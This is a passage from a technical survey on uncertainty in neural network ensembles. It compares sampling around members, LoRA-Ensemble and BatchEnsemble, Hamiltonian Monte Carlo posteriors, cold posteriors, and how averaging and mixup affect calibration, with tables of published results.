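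They then replaced each network with a distribution around it, either SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a Laplace approximation reshaped by a learned transformation so that it can be non-Gaussian. Each ensemble averaged 200 draws, divided equally among its networks. They also included SWA (stochastic weight averaging), which uses SWAG's mean w̄ without sampling. The table gives each method's average rank among the five (1 is best), with log-likelihood before the slash and ECE after it.

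| Around each network | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 4.6 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 2.7 / 1.9 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| SWA, no sampling | 3.5 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 3.4 | 3.1 / 3.2 |
| Laplace | 3.1 / 2.8 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 3.5 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.4 / 3.7 |
| Reshaped Laplace | 2.4 / 1.8 | 3.2 / 2.9 | 3.8 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.6 |

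Not sampling gave the worst log-likelihood with one network but the best results on both scores with ten or more. Accuracy differed little between the methods whenever there was more than one network.

Ranks hide the size of the differences, which were small for large ensembles. These are the scores on CIFAR-100, where Jordahn and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout:

| Around each network | NLL: 1 network | 5 | 20 | ECE: 1 network | 5 | 20 |
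|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 1.022 | 0.799 | 0.755 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | 0.960 | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| Laplace | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.942 | 0.820 | 0.797 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

Five plain networks had a much better NLL than any amount of sampling around one. The ECE columns suggest that sampling stops helping because it made a single network almost perfectly calibrated, and averaging several calibrated networks then lowered their confidence too far. Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each distribution for one network by its likelihood on validation data, which is a kind of calibration. They did not temperature-scale the ensembles, so some of the calibration lost by averaging may be easy to recover.

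The evidence for other explanations was weaker. The scores had already levelled off at 200 draws, so more draws would not help. Weighting the networks unequally would not help either, because the best weights on validation data were almost exactly equal. But shrinking the distributions improved the log-likelihood of the image ensembles in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10, SWAG with an intermediate width beat both full-width SWAG and no sampling, most clearly for five and ten networks. Sampling around members can therefore still help a little when tuned for the whole ensemble.

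Sampling kept a small advantage in distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even in ensembles of 10 and 20 members. The best method for distinguishing them varied with the dataset and network, and the advantage usually came with a worse score on ordinary test data.

Dropout was a partial exception, because ensembles of 20 dropout networks still had a better log-likelihood than ensembles of plain networks on the film reviews and molecules. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that dropout trained better networks there by limiting overfitting. An earlier study, *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022), supports this. It compared 50 plain networks with 50 dropout networks, using one pass through each. Dropout raised accuracy from 62.8% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10, and further passes per network changed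 little. So the gain probably came from training with dropout rather than from the extra sampling.

The dropout ensembles' advantage did not carry over to corrupted images, where they were less accurate than the plain ensembles (76.3% against 78.5% on CIFAR-10) and had a worse NLL on both datasets. Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to imitate near-exact posterior samples rather than to get the best scores, so other rates might do better.

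### BatchEnsemble and LoRA-Ensemble

BatchEnsemble and LoRA-Ensemble both share most of their weights and give each member a small modification, yet their published results point in opposite directions.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble with four members behaved almost exactly like a single network. Its accuracy was 93.8% on ordinary images and 54.7% on the most heavily corrupted ones, both slightly below the single network's. Its ECE was 0.032 and 0.308, both only slightly better than the single network's. On the corrupted images, its members' disagreement was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for four separate networks.

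When a small network was trained on MNIST digits, the BatchEnsemble members almost never predicted different digits, even on corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. Separately trained networks had dissimilar weights and often disagreed.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can represent only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks. This explains little, because the same is true of LoRA-Ensemble at low rank. Their experiments are better evidence, although they cover only an 18-layer network trained for 75 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues, who introduced BatchEnsemble in 2020, reported better results with wider networks and 250 to 375 passes. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute those better results to the larger networks but did not test this explanation.

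Mühlematter and colleagues report that LoRA-Ensemble matches or beats an ensemble of full networks on many tasks. They fine-tuned a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet. These are their results on CIFAR-100, with 16 members in each ensemble:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
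| BatchEnsemble | 68.8% | 0.102 | 1.093 |
| 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 |

Most of LoRA-Ensemble's lead comes from LoRA itself. One network with LoRA was almost as accurate as an ensemble of 16 fully fine-tuned networks and much better calibrated, probably because training so few weights limits overfitting. Averaging predictions removed about 14% of the errors in both ensembles, but it more than doubled the ECE with LoRA by making the predictions underconfident. Temperature scaling also nearly eliminates the difference in calibration. At the best temperature Mühlematter and colleagues tried, the ECE was 0.019 for the fully fine-tuned ensemble and 0.018 for LoRA-Ensemble, though LoRA-Ensemble still had the better NLL.

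The 16 full networks were also easier to beat than they look, because they were not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. They all started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in a new output layer. On photographs of skin lesions, LoRA-Ensemble did gain from diversity. Its members disagreed more than the full networks did, and averaging removed 29% of the LoRA members' errors, compared with 11% of the full networks' errors. Even a snapshot ensemble had a better NLL (0.431) on this task than the 16 full networks (0.536), which suggests that the full networks were a weak baseline.

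LoRA-Ensemble's advantage disappeared when Mühlematter and colleagues tested four-member ensembles of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. A deep ensemble reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for LoRA-Ensemble, 78.0% for the single network and 77.7% for BatchEnsemble. LoRA-Ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than the single network's.

Part of BatchEnsemble's poor result on the transformer comes from multiplying the pretrained weights instead of adding to them. Replacing the multiplication with addition raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% to 91.7%, which is still below the single network's 92.8%. BatchEnsemble also keeps training the shared weights. Mühlematter and colleagues think this makes the members nearly identical, but their own test only weakly supports that explanation. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 5,089 species, training the shared weights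 in LoRA-Ensemble cut its accuracy from 49.3% to 44.0%. A single LoRA network's accuracy also fell, from 47.7% to 42.8%, so most of the harm was to the individual networks. Averaging still added 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 when the shared weights were frozen.

LoRA-Ensemble is therefore a good choice when fine-tuning a large pretrained transformer anyway. The results do not show that small changes to shared weights can replace training separate networks from scratch.

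### Averaging the weights into one network

All of these ensembles need several forward passes per prediction. Averaging the members' weights gives a single network that needs only one, but this works only when the members lie in the same basin, or low-loss region. When Lion and colleagues took random weighted averages of five separately trained networks' weights, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 72 percentage points below the five networks' mean accuracy. Averaging the weights of copies saved during one long training run gave accuracy 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than that of the copies, depending on the dataset.

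Better accuracy need not bring better calibration. The experiments of Jordahn and colleagues allow a comparison between an ordinary network, its SWA version, and SWAG, which samples around such an average:

| Data and network | Accuracy: ordinary | SWA | NLL: ordinary | SWA | ECE: ordinary | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 93.8% | 94.2% | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
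| CIFAR-10, larger | 94.7% | 95.3% | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 73.9% | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.066 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| SST-2 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.031 |

On images, SWA made the network slightly more accurate but left it about as badly calibrated as before, while averaging predictions over SWAG's samples removed most of the ECE. On SST-2, SWA made every measure worse. Jordahn and colleagues think SWA's extra training led to more overfitting, because they had trained that language model from scratch on little data. The extra training may also account for some of the gain on images.

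Model soups apply the same idea to fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues introduced them in 2022, fine-tuning one pretrained network many times with different settings and averaging the resulting weights. The shared starting point usually keeps the networks close enough for averaging to work. The soups were often more accurate than the best single network, but they did not improve calibration as ensembles did, even when the networks differed only in their random seeds. This is probably because a soup is one network, with no members whose disagreement could lower its confidence.

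### Forcing the members to differ

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares et al., 2023) showed that training all the members together on the ensemble's loss tends to fail. Joint training seems natural if disagreement is what makes ensembles work, because it rewards disagreement. For squared error, the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus their variance, so minimizing it could in principle find the best balance between the two.

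Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 11. The ensemble's squared error is 1. If one prediction rises by 5 to 16 and the other falls by 5 to 6, the members' average squared error rises from 1 to 26 and their variance from 0 to 25, but the ensemble's error is still 1. Training on the ensemble's loss doesn't prevent such offsets, and those that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new inputs. Jeffares and colleagues found that jointly trained ensembles generalised worse.

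In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues trained hundreds of classifier ensembles with various rewards and penalties for disagreement among members. Rewarding disagreement could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and penalizing it often did the large-network ensembles no harm.

The reason is that large networks already give the correct class a probability close to 1 on most inputs. If three members all give it 0.98, none can go much higher, so they can differ much only if some go lower. Lowering one to 0.68 reduces the average to 0.88 and raises the ensemble's NLL from 0.02 to 0.13. Disagreement is useful on inputs the members would otherwise get wrong, but a general reward for disagreement also applies to the many inputs they get right.

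Some ways of increasing diversity do help. Balabanov and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a force that pushes members apart improved accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Mühlematter and colleagues made LoRA members more diverse by giving their corrections larger random starting values, without rewarding disagreement. On the skin lesions, as the average correlation between members' corrections fell from 0.99 to 0.70, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.2% and the NLL fell from 0.405 to 0.345. Reducing the correlation further, to 0.49, brought almost no additional gain. Larger starting values also change how well each member learns, so the improvement may not be due to diversity alone.

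## Experiments that sample the Bayesian posterior closely

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior determines how much an ensemble's members should differ. The predictions of members drawn from the posterior differ where the training data leave the answer open and agree elsewhere.

### What averaging over the posterior promises

Suppose someone draws one setting of the weights from the prior and uses that network to generate every label. Given the training data D, the probability that a new input x has label y is then exactly the posterior average p(y | x, D). The NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so no other prediction based on D has a better expected score. This also holds for shifted inputs if the same network generates their labels.

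Real labels come from people looking at photographs, and the usual prior, an independent Gaussian for each weight, is chosen mostly for convenience. If the prior or the model of the labels is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, and a single trained network may predict better than the posterior average.

When variational inference or the Laplace approximation gives poor results, the cause could be the posterior itself or the approximation. Finding out which requires sampling the posterior as exactly as possible, however much computation that takes.

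### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape, where low ground means high posterior probability. Let f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), which is the log posterior up to a constant. The sampler then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard normal number per weight.
2. Move the particle in many small steps of size Δ. Each step updates the momentum halfway, then the weights, then the momentum again:

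$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

3. Accept the end point (w′, m′) as the next sample with probability

$$\min\Bigl\{1,\ \exp\bigl(f(w')-f(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

and otherwise count the old weights again.

If the sampler simulated the particle's motion exactly, the exponent would be zero and it would accept every move. Finite steps introduce small errors, which the acceptance rule corrects for. The gradient ∇f uses the whole training set, so every small step takes a full pass through the data.

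### Sixty million passes through CIFAR-10

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 20-layer residual networks. They used 40,960 of the CIFAR training images, which gave each of their 512 processors 80 images. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, because it makes the posterior hard to define.

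Each trajectory was long enough for a particle to swing a quarter of a full cycle in a Gaussian as wide as the prior, which was meant to make successive samples nearly independent. On CIFAR-10, this took 70,248 steps per sample, and each step required a full pass through the data. Three chains each contributed 240 samples after the first 50 were discarded, which gave an ensemble of 720 members. Sampling therefore took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million, passes through the data, compared with 500 for a single network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50.

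The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over all corrupted versions of its test set, and the share of ordinary test images on which each method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC, this share is the agreement between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Same class as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
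| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than the single network and the deep ensemble on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The single network had the worst ECE, and the averaging methods had similar ECEs. On CIFAR-10, all the averaging methods were somewhat underconfident, and the deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated. Sampling the posterior more faithfully therefore improved accuracy and likelihood but did not clearly improve calibration over the other averaging methods.

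HMC's individual members were worse than ordinary trained networks. For some images, one member gave the correct class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0. But averaging the predictions of hundreds of members gave better results than an ordinary trained network.

The deep ensemble also approximated the posterior average fairly well. Its predictions agreed with HMC's as often as those of Langevin sampling did, and more often than those of variational inference did, although people often call variational inference Bayesian and deep ensembles non-Bayesian.

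Surprisingly, a single chain of Langevin sampling was more accurate than the deep ensemble on both ordinary and corrupted images, even though it took 10,000 passes through the data, less than half of the ensemble's training. But each chain kept 900 members, so every prediction requires running 900 networks.

HMC did not explore the posterior perfectly. The chains gave similar predictions for most images, but some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign that this affected the predictions, though no test can rule out that every chain missed some regions of the posterior.

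### The reversal on corrupted images

HMC lost its advantage on corrupted images. Its average accuracy was six percentage points below the deep ensemble's and about equal to the single network's. Under heavy corruption, the single network was more accurate than HMC. At the strongest level of pixelation, the single network classified 69% of the images correctly, while the average of HMC's 720 posterior samples classified 44% correctly.

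*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to directions in the input that never vary in the training data. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with value 0. The weights attached to them therefore have no effect on any training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. In each posterior sample, these weights are random draws from the prior.

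These values do harm only when noise brightens the corner pixels. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.45 and noise raises 100 of these pixels from 0 to 0.5, every hidden unit in the first layer receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.45 × 0.5 × √100, or about 2.2.

Averaging would cancel these random inputs in a linear model, but not in a neural network. A common type of hidden unit passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones. If its input should be 0 but is 2 in half the members and −2 in the others, its average output is 1 instead of 0.

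Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Weights that don't help to fit the data shrink towards zero, so the corners barely affect the trained network's predictions, even when they light up. A deep ensemble averages networks trained this way, so it is just as insensitive to the corners. Without weight decay, the weights on the corners would keep their random starting values and the ensemble would lose this protection.

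Always-black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value v, a hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ on those pixels receives v(w₁ + w₂) from them. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels differ then lets this random difference affect the hidden unit's input. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same happens for any exact linear relation among the inputs. In convolutional networks, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes.

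If this explanation is right, noise should do the most damage to HMC because it breaks such relations, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. On MNIST, HMC was competitive on shifted and rotated digits but weak on noisy ones. In a more direct test, the researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This hurt HMC but hardly affected the single network. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation hurt both about equally.

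They also changed the prior, giving the first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In their third setting, a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior helped little by itself. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC still did worse than the single network.

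The proposed cause is real, but it probably isn't the only one. The fault lies in the prior, because an independent Gaussian prior makes it likely that labels depend strongly on corner pixels, and the training images provide no evidence against this.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

One can sharpen or flatten a posterior with a temperature T:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

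This temperature acts on the distribution of the weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which acts on the logits. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a posterior with T below 1 is called cold. Setting T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting the prior and every training example ten times, and as T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain.

If the model and the prior are right, the Bayesian posterior (temperature T = 1) should give the best expected score. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that this posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, while much colder posteriors (T well below 1) predicted considerably better. They asked what use more accurate approximations would be if the true posterior predicts poorly.

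Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code for this experiment with and without data augmentation, and with two kinds of normalization layer. These are the results for the 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
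| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the training data was augmented and hurt when it was not. One plausible reason is that altered copies of an image provide extra evidence, but each image is still counted as one example in the posterior formula. A lower temperature partly makes up for this. On the film reviews, where HMC used no augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures tested, though colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

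HMC outperformed the other methods on ordinary images in a comparison where no method used data augmentation, a standard training technique. The table also shows that a sampler needing less compute reached 91.1% accuracy at T = 0.1 with augmentation, while HMC reached 89.6% without it.

However, augmentation does not fully explain why cooling helps. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes work that built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way and still found that cooling helped. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that cooling helped even without augmentation. They tested several approximate methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth.

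Cooling improved variational inference markedly, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and changed little for ensembles whose members repel one another during training. The choice among the four families of priors hardly mattered. Variational inference was the weakest method even at its best temperature, while the repelling ensembles often matched or beat a single network. Cheng and colleagues point to a 2026 result that independent Gaussians can overestimate the variance of the predictions, which cooling would partly correct.

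These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues did not run HMC. Data augmentation and a poor approximation of the posterior can each make cooling useful. When Izmailov and colleagues removed both, cooling no longer helped on ordinary test data. Tuning the temperature on validation data still makes sense with an approximate method, even though the Bayesian posterior corresponds to T = 1.

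The evidence on corrupted inputs is less clear. For a small network on noisy MNIST digits, cooling to T = 0.001 brought HMC's accuracy up to the single network's. In broader tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, cooling to T = 0.01 improved performance on some kinds of noise but worsened it on other corruptions, with little improvement on average.

### Sampling that starts from trained networks

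HMC uses much of its computation to find good regions of the weight space, which ordinary training does quickly. A Bayesian deep ensemble therefore trains several networks separately and then starts one sampling chain from each. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fast version called MILE.

In MILE, the particle moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient of the log posterior and a little random noise change only its direction. MILE has no acceptance step, so its samples are slightly biased, and it keeps the step size small to limit this bias. By default, each chain takes 50,000 steps to settle and tune itself, then takes 10,000 steps to collect samples and keeps only a fraction of them. MILE was up to ten times faster than earlier ensembles that used a self-tuning form of HMC, with equal or better predictions.

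MILE's chains follow the posterior itself and can move further from the trained networks, unlike the SWAG and Laplace samples that Jordahn and colleagues added to large ensembles with little benefit.

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) compared sampled ensembles with ordinary deep ensembles. The comparison included Ionosphere, a classification task with 351 records, and Airfoil, a regression task with 1,503. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1.

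| Data | Ensemble | NLL | Accuracy or root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 8,000 trained networks | 0.292 | 91.5% |
| Ionosphere | 1 sampled chain | 0.154 | 94.4% |
| Airfoil | 125 trained networks | −0.029 | 0.287 |
| Airfoil | 10 sampled chains | −0.766 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 trained networks | 0.534 | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 sampled chains | 0.515 | 82.7% |

On Ionosphere, one sampled member had about half the NLL of an ensemble of 8,000 trained members, which took nearly 1,000 times as much computation. By the 1/M law, an ensemble of 8,000 already has nearly all the gain that adding members can give. Sampling can still improve on it because it draws members from a different distribution.

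But the "one member" is a chain of about 1,000 weight settings, so this compares two large ensembles. The test set has only about 70 records, and the difference in accuracy is two records. Kobialka and colleagues also did not apply temperature scaling, which might have closed part of the gap in NLL.

The Airfoil comparison is more convincing, because both ensembles took about the same computation and the sampled one had half the error, but the trained networks may still have been a weak baseline. In their paper on *bde*, a software package that implements MILE for tabular data, Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Airfoil without tuning them. The deep ensemble's error was 0.365, worse than the 0.256 of a random forest, a standard method based on decision trees. MILE's error was 0.122. On a larger dataset of bicycle rentals, MILE's error (0.226) was again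 lower than the deep ensemble's (0.288), but higher than that of XGBoost, another tree-based method (0.214).

Adding chains beyond the first 10 to 20 improved results little, so a Bayesian deep ensemble does not need many trained networks. Each prediction still takes many forward passes, because each chain contributes up to 1,000 weight settings.

The advantage was much smaller on images. On CIFAR-10, sampling lowered the NLL by about 4% and raised accuracy by half a percentage point, with about 25% more computation. That is little extra computation for the improvement, but the network had only 76,106 parameters, while the ResNet-50 networks in the ImageNet benchmarks have about 25 million. This experiment also used an older sampler that works on small batches of data, because MILE needs the whole training set for every step.

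In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted MILE to small batches. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and they proved that the sampler drifts away from the posterior when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. On a ten-dimensional test distribution with a known answer, their measure of bias was 0.003 with equal noise in all directions and 0.502 with correlated noise. Rescaling the weights according to the noise in their gradients reduced the bias under correlated noise to 0.055.

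This removes the main computational obstacle to using MILE on large datasets, but it makes the posterior less exact. So far, the large gains from sampling have come from small tabular datasets and networks with under a few thousand weights. With so few records, many different networks fit the data about equally well, so averaging over them matters more than with a million photographs. These experiments give no good reason to expect gains as large as those on Ionosphere or Airfoil for networks of the size used on ImageNet.

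## Experiments in which averaging worsens calibration

Some of the ensembles described so far, such as the ten MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10, were more accurate than a single network but worse calibrated, because averaging tends to lower confidence. Each member gives the ensemble's chosen class at most the probability it gives its own top class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. Lowering confidence improves calibration when the members are overconfident and worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident.

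### Two calibrated networks with a miscalibrated average

Suppose two classes are equally common, and each of two networks receives its own signal, which indicates the correct class 80% of the time. The two signals' errors are independent. Each network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the class its signal indicates, so both are perfectly calibrated.

The networks agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of inputs. Their average confidence on these inputs is 0.8, but they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94.1% of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, where the average is 0.5 and either class is equally likely to be correct. Accuracy stays at 0.80. The NLL falls from 0.500 to 0.429, so the averaged prediction is more informative, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.68 × (0.941 − 0.8) = 0.096.

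Applying a temperature of 0.5 after averaging squares the averaged probabilities and rescales them. This turns 0.8 into 0.941 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The ECE returns to 0 and the NLL falls further, to 0.374.

If the networks see the same signals but state a different confidence, averaging can have the opposite effect on calibration:

| Confidence each network states | ECE: one network | ECE: average | NLL: one network | NLL: average |
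|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.640 | 0.374 |
| 0.80 (calibrated) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 0.70 (underconfident) | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0.526 | 0.498 |

The NLL improves in every row, as Jensen's inequality guarantees. The overconfident networks have the worst NLL individually but form the best ensemble, so the best settings for a single network may not be the best for an ensemble.

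### Why disagreement lowers confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2020, published 2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived an exact formula for this effect with two classes. Let y be 1 if the first class is correct and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that a model gives to the first class. They define the model's deviation from calibration as

$$\text{DC}(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2-p(1-p)\bigr]$$

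The first term is the squared error, and the second is the squared error expected if p were the true probability. A positive DC indicates overconfidence, because the model's errors are larger than expected from its probabilities, and a negative DC indicates underconfidence. A calibrated model has a DC of zero, but so does a model whose overconfidence on some inputs cancels its underconfidence on others.

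Because y² = y, the expression in brackets equals y − 2yp − p + 2p². All of its terms are linear in p except 2p², so only that term makes the DC of an average differ from the average of the DCs. For members p₁, …, p_M with weights w_i that add up to 1, the difference in the squares is

$$\sum_i w_ip_i^2-\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i\Bigr)^2=\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j(p_i-p_j)^2$$

Doubling this and taking the expectation over inputs gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

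$$\text{DC}\Bigl(\sum_i w_ip_i\Bigr)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{DC}(p_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The last sum is twice the variance of the members' predictions. Half of it is the reduction in squared error, and the other half comes from the less extreme probabilities. Disagreement therefore both improves the score and lowers confidence. If all members are calibrated and any two of them ever disagree, the average has a negative DC and cannot be calibrated.

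In the example with two calibrated networks, the predictions differ by 0.6 on 32% of inputs, so the expected squared difference is 0.1152. This pair appears twice in the sum, each time with a weight of 1/4, so the average has a DC of −0.0576.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, proved a related result for any number of classes. If each member's average confidence over a test set equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its average member is therefore underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. The ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so an ensemble that is five percentage points more accurate than the average of such members has an ECE of at least 5%.

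### Networks trained on blended images

Some training methods already make networks less confident. One of the most common is mixup, which blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

For example, an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Training on these soft labels makes the network less likely to give any class a probability near 1.

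Averaging can worsen the calibration of networks trained with mixup. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixup raised a single network's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5% and reduced its ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%. Averaging the predictions of 30 mixup networks raised accuracy further, to 70.7%, but increased the ECE to 13.9%.

The same effect appeared with stochastic sampling methods and the full CIFAR training sets. The table gives the ECE of 20 individual models trained with mixup and of their average.

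| Data and method | Individual models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SWAG | 3.17% | 4.36% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 6.55% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-100, SWAG | 3.34% | 5.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout | 4.92% | 9.05% |

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) compares ensembles trained with and without mixup. It tests deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble with four members each, and dropout with 20 passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. On ImageNet, where the paper tests only BatchEnsemble, mixup raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and hardly changed the ECE (2.0% to 2.1%).

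Two further experiments suggest that the soft labels cause the problem. Label smoothing leaves the images alone but takes a share of each label's probability from the true class and spreads it over the others. It also worsened the ensembles' ECE on CIFAR-10, especially when that share was 0.2 or more. AugMix, by contrast, combines several distortions of an image and keeps its label. Ensembles trained with AugMix did not become underconfident until Wen and colleagues added mixup as well. These are the results for BatchEnsemble:

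| Data | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 97.4% | 1.0% | 89.5% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix and mixup | 97.5% | 1.7% | 90.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix and selective mixup | 97.5% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix | 83.6% | 3.0% | 67.1% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix and mixup | 83.8% | 4.2% | 69.3% | 4.8% |
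| CIFAR-100 | AugMix and selective mixup | 83.7% | 2.4% | 68.7% | 4.4% |

On CIFAR-100, mixup worsened calibration on clean images but improved it on corrupted ones, where networks tend to be overconfident. Someone who expects badly corrupted images might reasonably accept some underconfidence on clean ones.

Wen and colleagues propose selective mixup as a correction. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on 2,500 validation images and apply mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. They applied it to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. For BatchEnsemble without AugMix, selective mixup reduced the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points for any kind of ensemble.

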